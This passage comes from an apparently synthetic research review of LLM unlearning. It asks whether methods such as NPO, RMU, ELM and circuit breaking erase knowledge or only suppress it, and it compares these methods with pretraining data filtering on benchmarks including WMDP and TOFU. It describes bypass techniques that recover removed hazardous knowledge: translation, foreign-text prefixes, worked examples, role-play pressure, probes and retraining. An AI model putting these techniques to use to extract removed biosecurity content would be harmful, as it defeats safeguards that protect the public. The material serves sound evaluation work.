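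Dang and colleagues model the disruption as random noise added to the activations. If the noise has variance η in every direction, the change in the model's output has mean zero and covariance ηJᵀJ, where J describes how strongly the output responds to small changes in the activations. A forget-set word would make the output erratic without pushing it toward any particular wrong answer. To reduce the disruption, they add a little random noise to the activations on retain-set text during unlearning. This made the models much less sensitive to forget-set words and left the forgetting intact.

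The two accounts predict different effects from deleting a keyword. An experimenter can compare them by calculating C(xᵢ, y) with y fixed as the correct answer. Before unlearning, "Oduya" makes a large positive contribution to "rhyme royal". If the name has become a trigger, its contribution is now negative, and deleting it makes the right answer more probable. If the name has instead lost its influence, its contribution has shrunk toward zero, so deleting it either changes nothing or makes the right answer slightly less probable. In practice, the experimenter would have to replace the name with a description, since nobody can answer a question about an unidentified poet.

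The difference matters for atypical-context prompts. If the usual cues trigger suppression, a prompt without them should bring the knowledge back, as cue-bound suppression predicts. If the cues merely no longer lead the model to the fact, leaving them out helps only if other words in the prompt still do.

Each account may be right about some methods. On news, drawing attention to keywords recovered about 70% of the forgotten answers after NPO but only 9.5% after RMU. RMU trains a model to disrupt its activations on forget-set text, so stressing a forget-set word could cause more disruption. On WMDP, however, the recovery after RMU was 63.4%, higher than for most other methods. WMDP's four-option questions make lucky recoveries more likely, but that applies to every method. Dang and colleagues' evidence is also limited because it comes from harmless questions. A word that spoils a harmless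 answer may be a trigger, but removing it would not necessarily bring back forgotten knowledge.

### Sentence templates in TOFU

Suppression can also be tied to the phrasing of an answer. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on all the invented authors in TOFU, then made it unlearn ten of them. They focused on questions that give an author's birthplace and date of birth and ask for the full name. The answers have nearly the same form, a standard opening followed by the name.

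They divided each answer into template tokens (the standard phrasing) and keyword tokens (the name), and calculated

loss ratio = average loss on template tokens / average loss on keyword tokens

The loss is high when the model assigns the tokens a low probability. A ratio of 1 would mean that unlearning had suppressed the opening and the name equally. Instead, the ratio rose steadily as unlearning went on. The opening probably gets most of the suppression because every answer in the forget set lowers the probability of the same opening, while only a few lower the probability of any given name.

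A rising ratio doesn't prove that the names are still available, since both parts of the answer could have become very improbable. Yoon and colleagues therefore gave the model the standard opening, up to the name, and let it continue. It produced the correct full name in about 90% of cases. At every stage of unlearning, it did so more often with the opening than with the question alone. With ten authors at most, 90% is only about nine names, but they counted only exact matches, and a model could hardly guess a name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The names were still in the model, and unlearning had mostly blocked the start of the sentence.

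To test whether the narrow forget set was responsible, the researchers had GPT-4o reword its questions in many ways and reran the unlearning. The loss ratio then settled near 1. Given the standard opening, the model named the author in 30% of cases after 25 steps of unlearning and in none after that. The wider forget set also did less damage: the model averaged 0.31 on authors it should remember, compared with 0.16 after unlearning with the original questions.

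Yoon and colleagues varied the forget set and saw the suppression change, which is the most direct evidence that a narrow forget set causes superficial suppression. But TOFU is an extreme case because its questions and answers are so uniform, while facts from ordinary training have no single template to suppress. The zero also doesn't prove that the names were erased, since they may have been suppressed more thoroughly.

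### Evidence from inside the model

A model should score low on every prompt whether its knowledge has been erased or is suppressed on all of them, so telling the two apart requires evidence other than its answers, such as its activations. Researchers train a probe, a small separate program, to predict a fact from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on facts it wasn't trained on, the activations must carry information about them.

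A language model's activations can contain information that its output does not reveal. The model's last step converts its activations into a score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. If a change in the activations adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities stay the same. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) use this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* to prove that activations can carry any amount of information about a fact while the output reveals none. The proof shows only that this is possible, so experiments are needed to determine whether it happens in practice.

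Several experiments suggest that the knowledge survives unlearning. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations on the same text before and after unlearning and found them almost unchanged through the first two-thirds of the layers. They diverged sharply only near the output. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found that linear probes, the simplest kind, could still extract information about the forgotten data. The more information remained, the more susceptible the model was to known attacks that reconstruct the data. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a probe to recognize memorization in general rather than any particular passage. It still worked after five published unlearning methods, however much they had changed the model's output. Such a probe can detect that a model has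 memorized a passage without recovering its content, so this result is weaker evidence that the content survives.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained probes that write out whole answers from the activations of a single layer. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, these probes generally recovered more of the removed material than appeared in the unlearned models' own output. RMU leaked more than NPO, although it had seemed to remove the knowledge when Li and colleagues tested it with linear probes. But Reisizadeh and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of the forget-set questions. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so a probe could have learned something about an author from the training questions and used it to answer the rest. They compared the probes' answers with the models' own output, so it's unclear how much the same probe would extract from a model that never learned the material.

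Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, addressed that problem by evaluating the tests themselves. He taught two small models the birthplaces of invented people, each born in one of twelve cities, and selected 48 of the people to be forgotten. He also trained reference models without those 48. He then built models in which the facts were certain to be suppressed, by applying NPO only to the upper layers and leaving the lower ones unchanged. A test that can't distinguish these models from the reference models can't detect this kind of suppression.

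The comparison uses AUROC, which is the chance that a forgotten fact picked at random from the model under test scores higher than one picked at random from the reference model, with ties split evenly. A value of 0.5 means the test can't distinguish the models, and values far from 0.5 in either direction mean it can. Reworded questions gave 0.51 to 0.58 for the deliberately suppressed models, so they failed to detect knowledge that was certainly there. The table gives results for other tests, including for models that had gone through ordinary NPO or RMU.

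| Test | Deliberately suppressed | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.91 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Further training on half of the facts, test on the other half | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

The linear probe detected the deliberate suppression but found almost nothing after NPO or RMU, which suggests that those methods erased the facts. But further training restored the facts more readily than expected if the model had never learned them. The two tests disagreed even though both had passed the check on known cases. Kaleem suggests that relearning depends on parameters that stay close to their earlier values even when the activations no longer carry a signal that a linear probe can detect. Chance-level probe accuracy is therefore poor evidence of erasure. His result also seems to conflict with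 Goel and colleagues' finding that linear probes still work after unlearning, though the two studies used different models and data.

The last row of the table shows the same overshooting as RULE's results on TOFU. At the smaller model size, the log probability of the right city averaged −9 for the reference model and −33 to −36 after NPO. Much of the drop was general damage, since the log probability also fell by about 16 for people whom no model had learned about, but it fell by a further 8 to 10 for the forgotten people. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, this extra drop rules out erasure, because parameters that make the right answer especially unlikely still depend on what that answer is.

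Kaleem's largest model has about 600 million parameters, and each fact is a single word. NPO reached the required level of forgetting in that model only after he relaxed his limit on damage to general ability.

### Evidence from further training

Deeb and Roger set the pattern for this kind of test in 2024. They collected facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn them all. They then trained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth, 157 questions. If the facts are gone, practice on some of them shouldn't help with the others. The result was a recovery rate:

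accuracy of the unlearned model after this training / accuracy of the original model after the same training

For facts the model learned in ordinary training, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. The rate is based on raw accuracy, so lucky guesses inflate it a little. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a rate of 88% would fall to 83% after correcting for chance.

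The practice might have taught the model something about the test questions, as Feng and colleagues later found with TOFU. Deeb and Roger checked for this using randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never seen these birthdays scored at most 31.2% after practice, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Deeb and Roger could run this check only on the invented birthdays, and the results were mixed. After the model was taught the birthdays and then made to unlearn them with RMU, practice brought most of them back. The recovery rate was below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that is about the score of a model that never learned them. So some methods may come close to real erasure for facts added in a short extra round of training. They warn that tests on such facts, including TOFU, can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

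Whether unlearned facts come back can depend on the text used for further training. Yoon and colleagues made a model unlearn ten TOFU authors, then trained it on questions about other authors' names. In one comparison, 23 steps of this training brought back 80% of the missing names, while the same amount of training on other facts about the unlearned authors brought back none. The questions about other authors contained no information about the missing names, so they can't have taught the model those names. They did share a sentence template with the missing answers, which fits the finding that unlearning had mostly suppressed the template. A failure to recover facts may therefore show only that the tester chose the wrong training text. Doshi and Cooper Stickland found with WMDP that even training on unrelated text can bring back unlearned knowledge.

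In other tests, retraining both recovers knowledge and teaches it again. Reisizadeh and colleagues unlearned news articles from MUSE, retrained the models on part of them, and measured how closely the models could continue passages from the forget set. Retraining raised the score of the model unlearned with NPO from 0.3 to 41.5, compared with 56.3 for the original model. With two other unlearning methods, the score after retraining reached 73.2 and 78.9. A model can't recover more than it had, so the retraining must have taught at least some of the text again. Part of the NPO model's gain may also be new learning.

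### The objection that retraining makes a new model

Zhang and colleagues object that further training changes the parameters and so produces a new model, whose answers don't show what the old one could do. They therefore allowed only changes to the prompt in their own experiment.

One version of the objection is that the new training taught the models the facts. Deeb and Roger's tests with birthdays and Kaleem's with reference models largely rule this out, because the same training did little or nothing for models that had never learned the facts. Information about the facts must therefore have survived in the old parameters, which is enough to reject erasure.

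The objection is stronger as a claim about access, because the old parameters may hold a fact that no prompt could bring out. This matters for a company that offers a model only through a website, since users can change their prompts but not the parameters. It matters much less for a model that anyone can download, because whoever wants the knowledge can retrain the model. Data filtering also has its clearest advantage for downloadable models, as filtered models resist retraining for much longer.

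Two of the experiments avoid the objection because they did not change the parameters. Zhang and colleagues recovered about half of the forgotten news answers by changing only the prompt, and Yoon and colleagues recovered about nine of the missing names by supplying the start of the sentence. However, both prompts gave the model extra help, and neither experiment tested an atypical-context prompt, which takes cues away.

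Retraining results can't predict how a model will respond to prompts without the usual cues, because removed facts should return under both kinds of suppression. Further training brought the facts back in Kaleem's deliberately suppressed models, but the suppressed models answered hardly more reworded questions correctly than the reference model did. Those questions still named the person, and the name may have been the cue that triggered the suppression.

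## Changing the answer format

The four answer options are the easiest of the five contextual cues to remove from the quiz item about Marit Oduya, because the experimenter can delete them without changing the question. Deleting them could raise the score if they trigger suppression, but it could also lower the score, because a model that knows little about the subject would find it harder to guess.

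### How each format scores the same fact

Suppose the fact is that Oduya wrote *The Salt Ledger* in rhyme royal, and the correct option is C. The standard multiple-choice test counts the answer as right if C is more probable than each of A, B and D, even if its probability is only 1%.

In a fill-in test, also called a cloze test, the model sees the question without the options. The program scores each of the four candidate answers by its average log probability per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage:

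score(*a*) = (1/|*a*|) · log P(*a* | question)

where |*a*| is the number of tokens in answer *a*. Suppose "rhyme royal" has three tokens and a total log probability of −3.6, while "ottava rima" has two tokens and a total of −3.4. The totals favor ottava rima, but the averages are −1.2 and −1.7, so rhyme royal wins. Chance is still about 25%, since the program picks among four candidates, but the model can no longer compare the options and rule some out.

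In a free-answer test, the model writes a reply, and a judge (usually another model) decides whether it contains the right answer.

All three formats can mislead. Multiple choice gives credit for answers reached by elimination and doesn't show whether the model can still write a sentence. A fill-in test gives no credit to a model that would have described the form as Chaucer's seven-line stanza. It also doesn't work for questions that make sense only with their options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions from their fill-in test, leaving 1,076. A low free-answer score can result from ignorance, refusal or gibberish, and a careless judge can raise or lower it.

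The answer format can even reverse the conclusion about whether a method works. Feng and colleagues took 100 questions from each WMDP subject and searched for the shortest string that, when added to the prompt, made Zephyr-7B answer correctly, counting a success if the string was short enough. When the correct letter only had to rank above the other three, unlearning with RMU or NPO lowered the success rate slightly. When it had to rank above every other token in the vocabulary, both methods lowered the rate greatly. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the rate, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

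### Models that never read the material

*Deep Ignorance* provides a reference model for WMDP, which most of this research lacks. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch, varying only the training text. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of English web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and worked instructions. They aimed for only about 50% on the WMDP biology questions with unfiltered data, so these models are weaker than other downloadable models of their size.

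The filter uses a list of scientific terms. A language model extracted terms from 15,231 papers in Li and colleagues' biology forget set, then checked each one for relevance. O'Brien and colleagues kept the 6,178 terms that were concentrated in such papers. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. The strong filter discards the rest. The weak filter also discards them in the main phase, but in the final phase it sends them to a trained classifier, which discards about half. Even with the classifier in both phases, filtering adds less than 1% to the computation used for training.

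The list relies on technical terms, one of the usual cues, so a relevant text in everyday words would pass without review. O'Brien and colleagues found that the list catches 98% of relevant documents, but their check was unlikely to reveal this weakness. They tested the list on research papers, the same papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and web pages that the list had already flagged, which excluded any relevant web page without the terms. The models' scores are better evidence of how much relevant text got through.

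Filtering did little damage to other knowledge, even though the strong filter removed almost a tenth of the documents. Accuracy on MMLU was 44.9% without a filter, 44.8% with the weak filter and 43.2% with the strong one. O'Brien and colleagues therefore think developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

### What the options give away

Always picking the longest option gives the right answer on 46% of the WMDP biology questions. To see how much else the options reveal, O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the options without the questions. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. All three were right on 405 questions, whereas three models guessing independently would all be right on about 20. According to its developers, one of the three has a training cutoff before WMDP's release, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test. O'Brien and colleagues call the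 405 questions shortcut questions and the other 868 robust.

| Model | All questions | Shortcut | Robust | Fill-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, for comparison | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

The strong filter lowered accuracy by 24 points on the shortcut questions but by only 8.5 on the robust ones. The larger drop probably occurred because many shortcut questions have complete statements as options, only one of which is true. A model that knows the biology can recognize the true statement without seeing the question. If the shortcuts were only tricks, such as choosing the longest option, a filtered model should have done nearly as well on these questions as an unfiltered one. Dropping them therefore makes the test measure less real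 knowledge as well as removing guessing aids, so the robust questions may understate the filter's effect.

Every model scores lower on the fill-in test, including Llama, which had no knowledge removed. Llama scores 26 points lower on it than on the full multiple-choice test. A low fill-in score is therefore evidence of removal only if the original model's fill-in score is clearly higher.

The two formats also give different estimates of how much knowledge remains after filtering. On the robust questions, the model with the strong filter is 9.7 points above chance and the unfiltered model is 18.2 points above, so 53% of the margin remains. On the fill-in questions, the filtered model is at chance, so none of the margin remains. The model parameters are identical in both tests. Either the answer options still help a model that lacks the facts, or the filtered model has some faint knowledge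 that doesn't show up on the fill-in test because the test is too hard. The second explanation is plausible because even the unfiltered model is only 11 points above chance on the fill-in questions.

A third possible explanation for the low multiple-choice scores is that the filter removed so many exam-like documents that the models were unused to the format. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training two finished models on 98,764 multiple-choice items from other subjects, after removing any that the term list flagged. On the robust questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, and the model with the weak filter from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap between them stayed at almost 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it. O'Brien and colleagues did not repeat the test with the strong filter.

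### Why filtering and circuit breaking trade places

O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Accuracy was slightly lower with circuit breaking than with filtering on the robust multiple-choice questions, but slightly higher on the fill-in questions, so which method appeared more effective depended on the test.

The difference could come from what each method takes away. Filtering removes facts but leaves the model able to read biology, so the model can still use clues in the answer options. Circuit breaking disrupts the processing of text on the subject, which would impair guessing as well as recall. The multiple-choice prompt also contains more technical terms that can trigger this disruption than the bare question does.

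Their open-book test supports this account. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a different paper in the forget set. The closed-book version gives the model only the question and options, while the open-book version adds the abstract, which contains the answer. The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book version and close to the unfiltered model on the open-book version. The circuit-broken models did poorly even when given the abstract.

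The open-book result also helps explain why the filtered models failed the closed-book test. They could handle the vocabulary and format well enough to answer when given the abstract, so they failed without it because they lacked the knowledge. The cause of a circuit-broken model's closed-book failure is less clear.

In practice, the same result is a weakness of filtering, because a model that can search the web can look up what its developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its own model could use this by giving only approved users access to a database of the missing material. Filtering followed by circuit breaking protected against more kinds of attack than either method alone. No combination worked when the tester trained the model further and then supplied the abstract.

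Further training alone separates the two methods most clearly. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on the forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. This set consists of biology papers, including the sources of the test questions, so the training teaches the missing material directly. The filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered model's starting score, while the circuit-broken model returned to that score after a little training. When the training text was general encyclopedia articles instead, the filtered models gained nothing, but circuit breaking soon stopped working. Those articles can hardly have taught the model specialized biology, so circuit breaking must have suppressed knowledge that was still there.

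O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models are more than ten times as resistant as earlier safeguards. They add that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run a hundred could probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be the cost of collecting good training text.

### Written answers on WMDP

Fan and colleagues tested twelve unlearning methods on WMDP biology by having an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write its answers. They placed two sample answers before each question to show the expected form. The entailment score is the share of replies that a second model classifies as implying the correct answer. Because the second model could be wrong, they repeated the scoring with others, including GPT-4o-mini.

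| Method | Entailment score | With GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| ELM | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| DPO, which trains the model to prefer a refusal to the right answer | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The judges agree on the broad pattern. NPO and RMU have nearly the same multiple-choice accuracy, at 28% and 27%, but RMU appears to leave eight times as much knowledge as NPO in written answers.

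But NPO's near-zero score is weak evidence of what the model has forgotten. In an example from Fan and colleagues, the models unlearned with NPO and RMU both pick the same wrong letter, and both write nonsense when asked to answer in words. They found that NPO had pushed the scores for all four letters down to similar low values, far below those of the nonsense tokens, so the choice among the letters meant little. RMU had left the letters' scores closer to the original model's and mainly changed their order.

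NPO also damaged abilities outside biology. When Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, the two methods kept similar accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU, with 72% for NPO and 76% for RMU. On school mathematics problems, which require a written solution, RMU kept 90% and NPO kept 0%. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide the loss of abilities a model should keep, as well as the presence of knowledge it should have lost. NPO's advantage in written biology answers was also smaller on this model, with scores of 0.28 for NPO and 0.34 for RMU.

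The written test may also have included the answer options in its prompts. In the printed example, the original model's reply gives an option's letter along with its text, which it probably couldn't do unless it had seen the options. That would explain why the original model scores 0.70, close to what a similar Llama model gets on multiple choice and well above the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues measured without options. If the options were included, a model that copied one at random would score about 0.25. DPO's 0.24 would then be no better than guessing, and RMU's 0.16 would be worse, presumably because many replies were unusable. Only ELM's 0.38 would clearly exceed guessing, and shortcuts in the options could account for some of that.

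### Hidden knowledge or lost guessing aids

Two further experiments with the filtered models show that a multiple-choice score can rise without hidden knowledge coming out, even though a rise after a format change looks like a sign of it. In one, O'Brien and colleagues adjusted the models' activations directly, using 32 separate questions to tune the change until the models tended to answer correctly. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not on fill-in ones. They suspect that the adjustment brought out general tactics for choosing among options.

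In the other, they added deliberately false biology papers to the final phase of training, hoping to make the models harder to retrain. The filtered models' scores often rose instead. False papers should not teach correct facts, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to use clues in the questions. In an ordinary unlearned model, either rise could easily have been mistaken for recovered knowledge.

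Evidence of hidden knowledge is stronger when the new format makes the answer no easier to guess. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried to remove individual research-paper claims from models, as one might want to do after a retraction. They wrote up to eight questions per claim in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill-in, and assertion-reason, where the model judges a statement and a proposed reason for it. They divided the questions into two sets that covered the same claims, used one set for unlearning and tested on both.

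On computer science claims, gradient ascent with a retain loss lowered OLMo-3-7B's accuracy from 94% to 58% on the questions it had trained on, but only from 89% to 88% on the other set. Guessing can't easily explain a score that hardly changed, so the model must have kept most of what it had used to answer those questions. It is less certain that this was the claim itself, because Paul and colleagues included only questions that OLMo already answered reliably, which would favor easy ones, and had no comparison model that had never read the papers. They also found more forgetting on true-or-false and assertion-reason questions than on the other two formats.

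The effect did carry over in some of their tests. With NPO and a retain loss, a Llama model's accuracy on medical claims fell from 72% to 27% on the trained questions and from 56% to 15% on the others. Its accuracy on MMLU also fell, from 65% to 47%, so general damage to the model probably explains some of the carry-over.

Ye and colleagues' benchmark on famous people includes a format that gives almost no help with guessing. The model has to spell the answer one character at a time, so it produces different tokens from those that unlearning made improbable. On a Llama model, gradient ascent cut the probability of the right answer by 42% when the model answered normally and by 15% when it spelled the answer out. This is consistent with unlearning having suppressed particular tokens but left the fact in place. The result was less clear on Mistral, where NPO cut the probability of spelled answers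 by 80% for people the model was meant to forget, but also by 72% for people it should have remembered, so NPO had mostly damaged the model's ability to spell.

Ye and colleagues try to avoid dependence on format with their own method, which changes how the model represents the person. They edit one layer so that the name "Stephen King", for example, leads to the model's knowledge of Donald Trump. On the Llama model, this cut the probability of the right answer by 71% for plain questions, 60% for fill-in sentences and 29% for spelled answers, more than any of the four standard methods they tested. For multiple choice, the probability fell by 24%, from 0.71 to 0.54. Guessing would give the right letter a probability of about 0.25, so about 62% of the model's original advantage over guessing remained, compared with 69% after gradient ascent and 91% after training the model to say "I don't know".

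## Rewording the question

An experimenter can instead keep the four options in the quiz item about Marit Oduya and reword the question. "Stanzaic form" might become "kind of verse", or the question might become a conversation between two people. Answering still requires the same fact, and random guessing still scores 25%. If technical terms trigger the suppression, the model should score higher when the question is worded plainly.

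### Early tests on novels and famous people

In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model forget Harry Potter. They took text about the novels, replaced the names and terms specific to the books with generic words, and trained the model on the altered text. To test the model, they gave it passages to continue and had GPT-4 rate how familiar the model seemed with the novels. The rating was 77% lower than the original model's.

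Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, suspected that this measure favored the unlearning method, because a high rating requires terms from the novels, which the training had taught the model to avoid. So they also asked trivia questions. The gap between the original and unlearned models was much smaller on questions with two options, and the unlearned model did better than the original on short-answer questions. The training had changed how the model continued a story but had little effect on how it answered questions.

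Two jailbreak prompts modestly raised the unlearned model's familiarity rating. Adding the first lines of the first book, or a summary, also raised it, although the model could have picked up some Harry Potter terms from the added text. Lynch and colleagues also gave the altered prompts to the original model. Translating the prompts sharply lowered both models' ratings, so much of the unlearned model's drop came from the change of language.

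RWKU, the benchmark on famous people that Jin and colleagues released later in 2024, includes altered questions, some of which change the wording. One kind reverses the question so that the person becomes the answer. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) also lists synonym changes and questions in other languages. Other kinds pressure the model to comply, for example by giving it a role to play. After unlearning with six methods, models revealed more on the altered questions and fill-in sentences than on plain questions.

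Jin and colleagues kept only questions that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had answered correctly before unlearning. Llama's wrong answers after unlearning therefore reflect a change in the model, but Phi-3, the other model they tested, may never have known some of the answers. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) describes its altered-question score as the worst case over all kinds of alteration, so readers can't tell from it whether new wording or pressure to comply brought the answer out.

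### Where a gain of 1,750% came from

Doshi and Cooper Stickland tested many more rewordings. They applied RMU and LLMU to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B and used three sets of questions, for 12 cases in total. Two were the biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. For the third, they tried to remove biology as a whole, using Wikipedia articles as the forget set and ten MMLU subjects, from anatomy to nutrition, as the test.

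Their 25 rewordings include turning the question into a poem or a conversation, replacing jargon with common words, replacing terms with defined variables, putting unrelated text before the question, and translating it. They also tried worked examples, putting five answered questions from another subject, such as physics or law, before the real one. Translation gave the highest accuracy in five cases, worked examples in another five, and removing jargon in one. In the remaining case, no variant beat the original wording.

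Doshi and Cooper Stickland expected technical vocabulary to make the models refuse. Removing jargon worked best for Llama with RMU on cybersecurity, and that result partly supports their expectation. Accuracy rose from 6.0% to 16.4%, which implies that the answer rate rose from 18% to 60%. But accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 33.6% to 27.4%, so the plainer wording mostly produced more guesses.

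The largest reported gain is 1,750%, for Llama with LLMU on cybersecurity. The table compares it with the biology case that rose by 1,150%. Translation was the best variant in both cases. In cells with two figures, the first is for the usual wording and the second is for the best variant.

| Llama with LLMU | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.0% → 17.8% | 3.0% → 37.4% |
| Answer rate | 2% → 38% | 5% → 77% |
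| Accuracy when answered | 51.4% → 46.8% | 59.4% → 48.6% |
| Original model, usual wording | 46.6% | 71.0% |
| Share of the original's advantage over guessing | 2% → 38% | 4% → 39% |

The gain on cybersecurity is so large mainly because the starting score was so low. An accuracy of 1.0% means about 20 right answers out of 1,987, and one more or fewer would change the gain by about 90 percentage points. The model answered about 750 questions instead of about 40, but it was no more accurate on the ones it answered. Its overall score stayed below the 25% expected from guessing.

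The 750 answers are still evidence that some knowledge survived. The model got 46.8% right, about the same as the original model's accuracy on all the questions. The questions it answered may have been easier than the rest, but guessing would have given only 25%.

The last row of the table puts the two cases on the same scale by counting every unanswered question as a one-in-four guess and then correcting for chance. For cybersecurity, the raw score of 17.8% plus a quarter of the unanswered 62% gives 33.3%, or 11.1% after correction. That is 38% of the original model's corrected score of 28.8%. The biology share is almost the same, even though the reported gain is much smaller and the raw score is twice as high. Both shares use the original model's score in English, so they are too low if that model does worse in translation.

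The Wikipedia experiment provides better evidence against erasure. Worked examples were the most effective variant in three of its four cases, and each time they raised both the answer rate and the accuracy when answered. For Llama with RMU, five examples from jurisprudence raised the answer rate from 40% to 89% and accuracy when answered from 34.2% to 42.4%. Examples about law are very unlikely to teach a model biology, and extra guessing can't explain why the model got a larger share right while answering more than twice as many questions. Picking the best of 42 variants probably inflated the figures somewhat.

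### Eight methods under the same kinds of rewording

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, used the same kinds of variants to test eight unlearning methods on WMDP biology, with models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. They scored each answer in two ways. The first checks whether the model's next token is one of the four answer letters and, if so, whether it is the right one. The second takes the most probable of the four letters, even when the model would have written something else.

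The table gives results of the second kind for a Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion parameters. The ten variants are three translations, three kinds of unrelated text before the question, and four rewordings in English. The last column shows accuracy on a 100-question sample of MMLU, as a check for general damage to the model.

| Method | Usual wording | Best of ten variants | MMLU sample |
|---|---|---|---|
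| ELM | 32.5% | 54.7% | 58% |
| PB&J (PullBack & proJect) | 32.3% | 35.2% | 61% |
| Circuit breaking | 32.4% | 32.7% | 59% |
| RMU | 27.3% | 29.9% | 53% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 30.0% | 31.7% | 50% |
| TAR (designed to resist retraining) | 27.1% | 31.0% | 50% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 27.4% | 28.8% | 46% |
| RepNoise (representation noising) | 25.3% | 26.8% | 37% |

ELM is the clear exception. For the other seven methods, the best variant scores less than four points above the usual wording. Chance would put the best of ten independent scores about two points above a model's true level, so little of the gap needs another explanation. Some of this robustness may come from general damage to the models, as Jang and colleagues note. The model treated with RepNoise scored only 37% on the MMLU sample, so it may be too weak to answer many biology questions in any wording.

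ELM was vulnerable to unrelated foreign-language text placed before the question. With this text added, an ELM version of Zephyr-7B scored 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model on the plain questions. The ELM version was therefore 32.3 points above chance, about 78% of the original's 41.5. Without the added text, the share was about 12%. The text raised the scores of all five ELM models in the study by between 18 and 25 points, so the result was not just luck from trying many prompts.

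This variant is not an atypical-context prompt because it removes no contextual cues: the question that follows is still in English, with its technical terms and four options. Rewording the question itself had little effect on the ELM version of Zephyr. It scored between 28% and 33% when the question was written as a conversation, as a poem, with variables or without jargon, compared with 30% for the usual wording. Technical terms do not seem to trigger the suppression in ELM.

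The start of the prompt may matter more. Putting unrelated English text first raised the score to about 40%, so part of the effect comes from any added text, and the foreign language adds to it. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way the foreign text splits into tokens may disrupt the suppression, but leave this to future work. Alternatively, ELM may have learned to suppress the subject mainly in text that opens with it, as its training passages probably did.

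Linear probes could also recover the answers from the model's activations after ELM when the foreign text was present. After RMU, the probes recovered no meaningful information, with or without the foreign text.

### Two readings of the same RMU model

Doshi and Cooper Stickland concluded that unlearning teaches a model a filter, which simple changes to the prompt can bypass. Jang and colleagues concluded that RMU removes knowledge robustly. Yet both tested the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and their measurements on the usual wording nearly match:

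| Zephyr-7B with RMU, WMDP biology | Doshi and Cooper Stickland | Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unanswered counted as wrong | 14.6% | 14.3% |
| Answer rate | 37% | 37% |
| Accuracy when answered | 39.1% | 38.7% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the papers score a missing answer. Doshi and Cooper Stickland count it as wrong, so accuracy doubles from 14.6% to 29.3% when a translation gets the model to answer 91% of the questions. In their main comparison, Jang and colleagues score a reply in the wrong format as 25%, the expected accuracy of a random guess. Under that rule, the same translation would raise accuracy only from 30.3% to 31.5%.

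Jang and colleagues also checked whether the model knew the answers to questions where it failed to give a letter. They took the most probable of the four letters as its answer, and it was right 25.2% of the time, which is chance, so the letter probabilities showed no sign of hidden knowledge. Rewording the questions also made little difference, as the most probable letter was right for 27% to 33% of the questions across all variants. Removing jargon lowered the answer rate from 37% to 31%, the opposite of its effect on Llama in the cybersecurity case.

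The model was still right on 39% of the questions it answered, which Jang and colleagues take as some support for the filter account. But it may have answered the easier questions, or those whose options give away the answer, so the 39% is weak evidence that it has biological knowledge.

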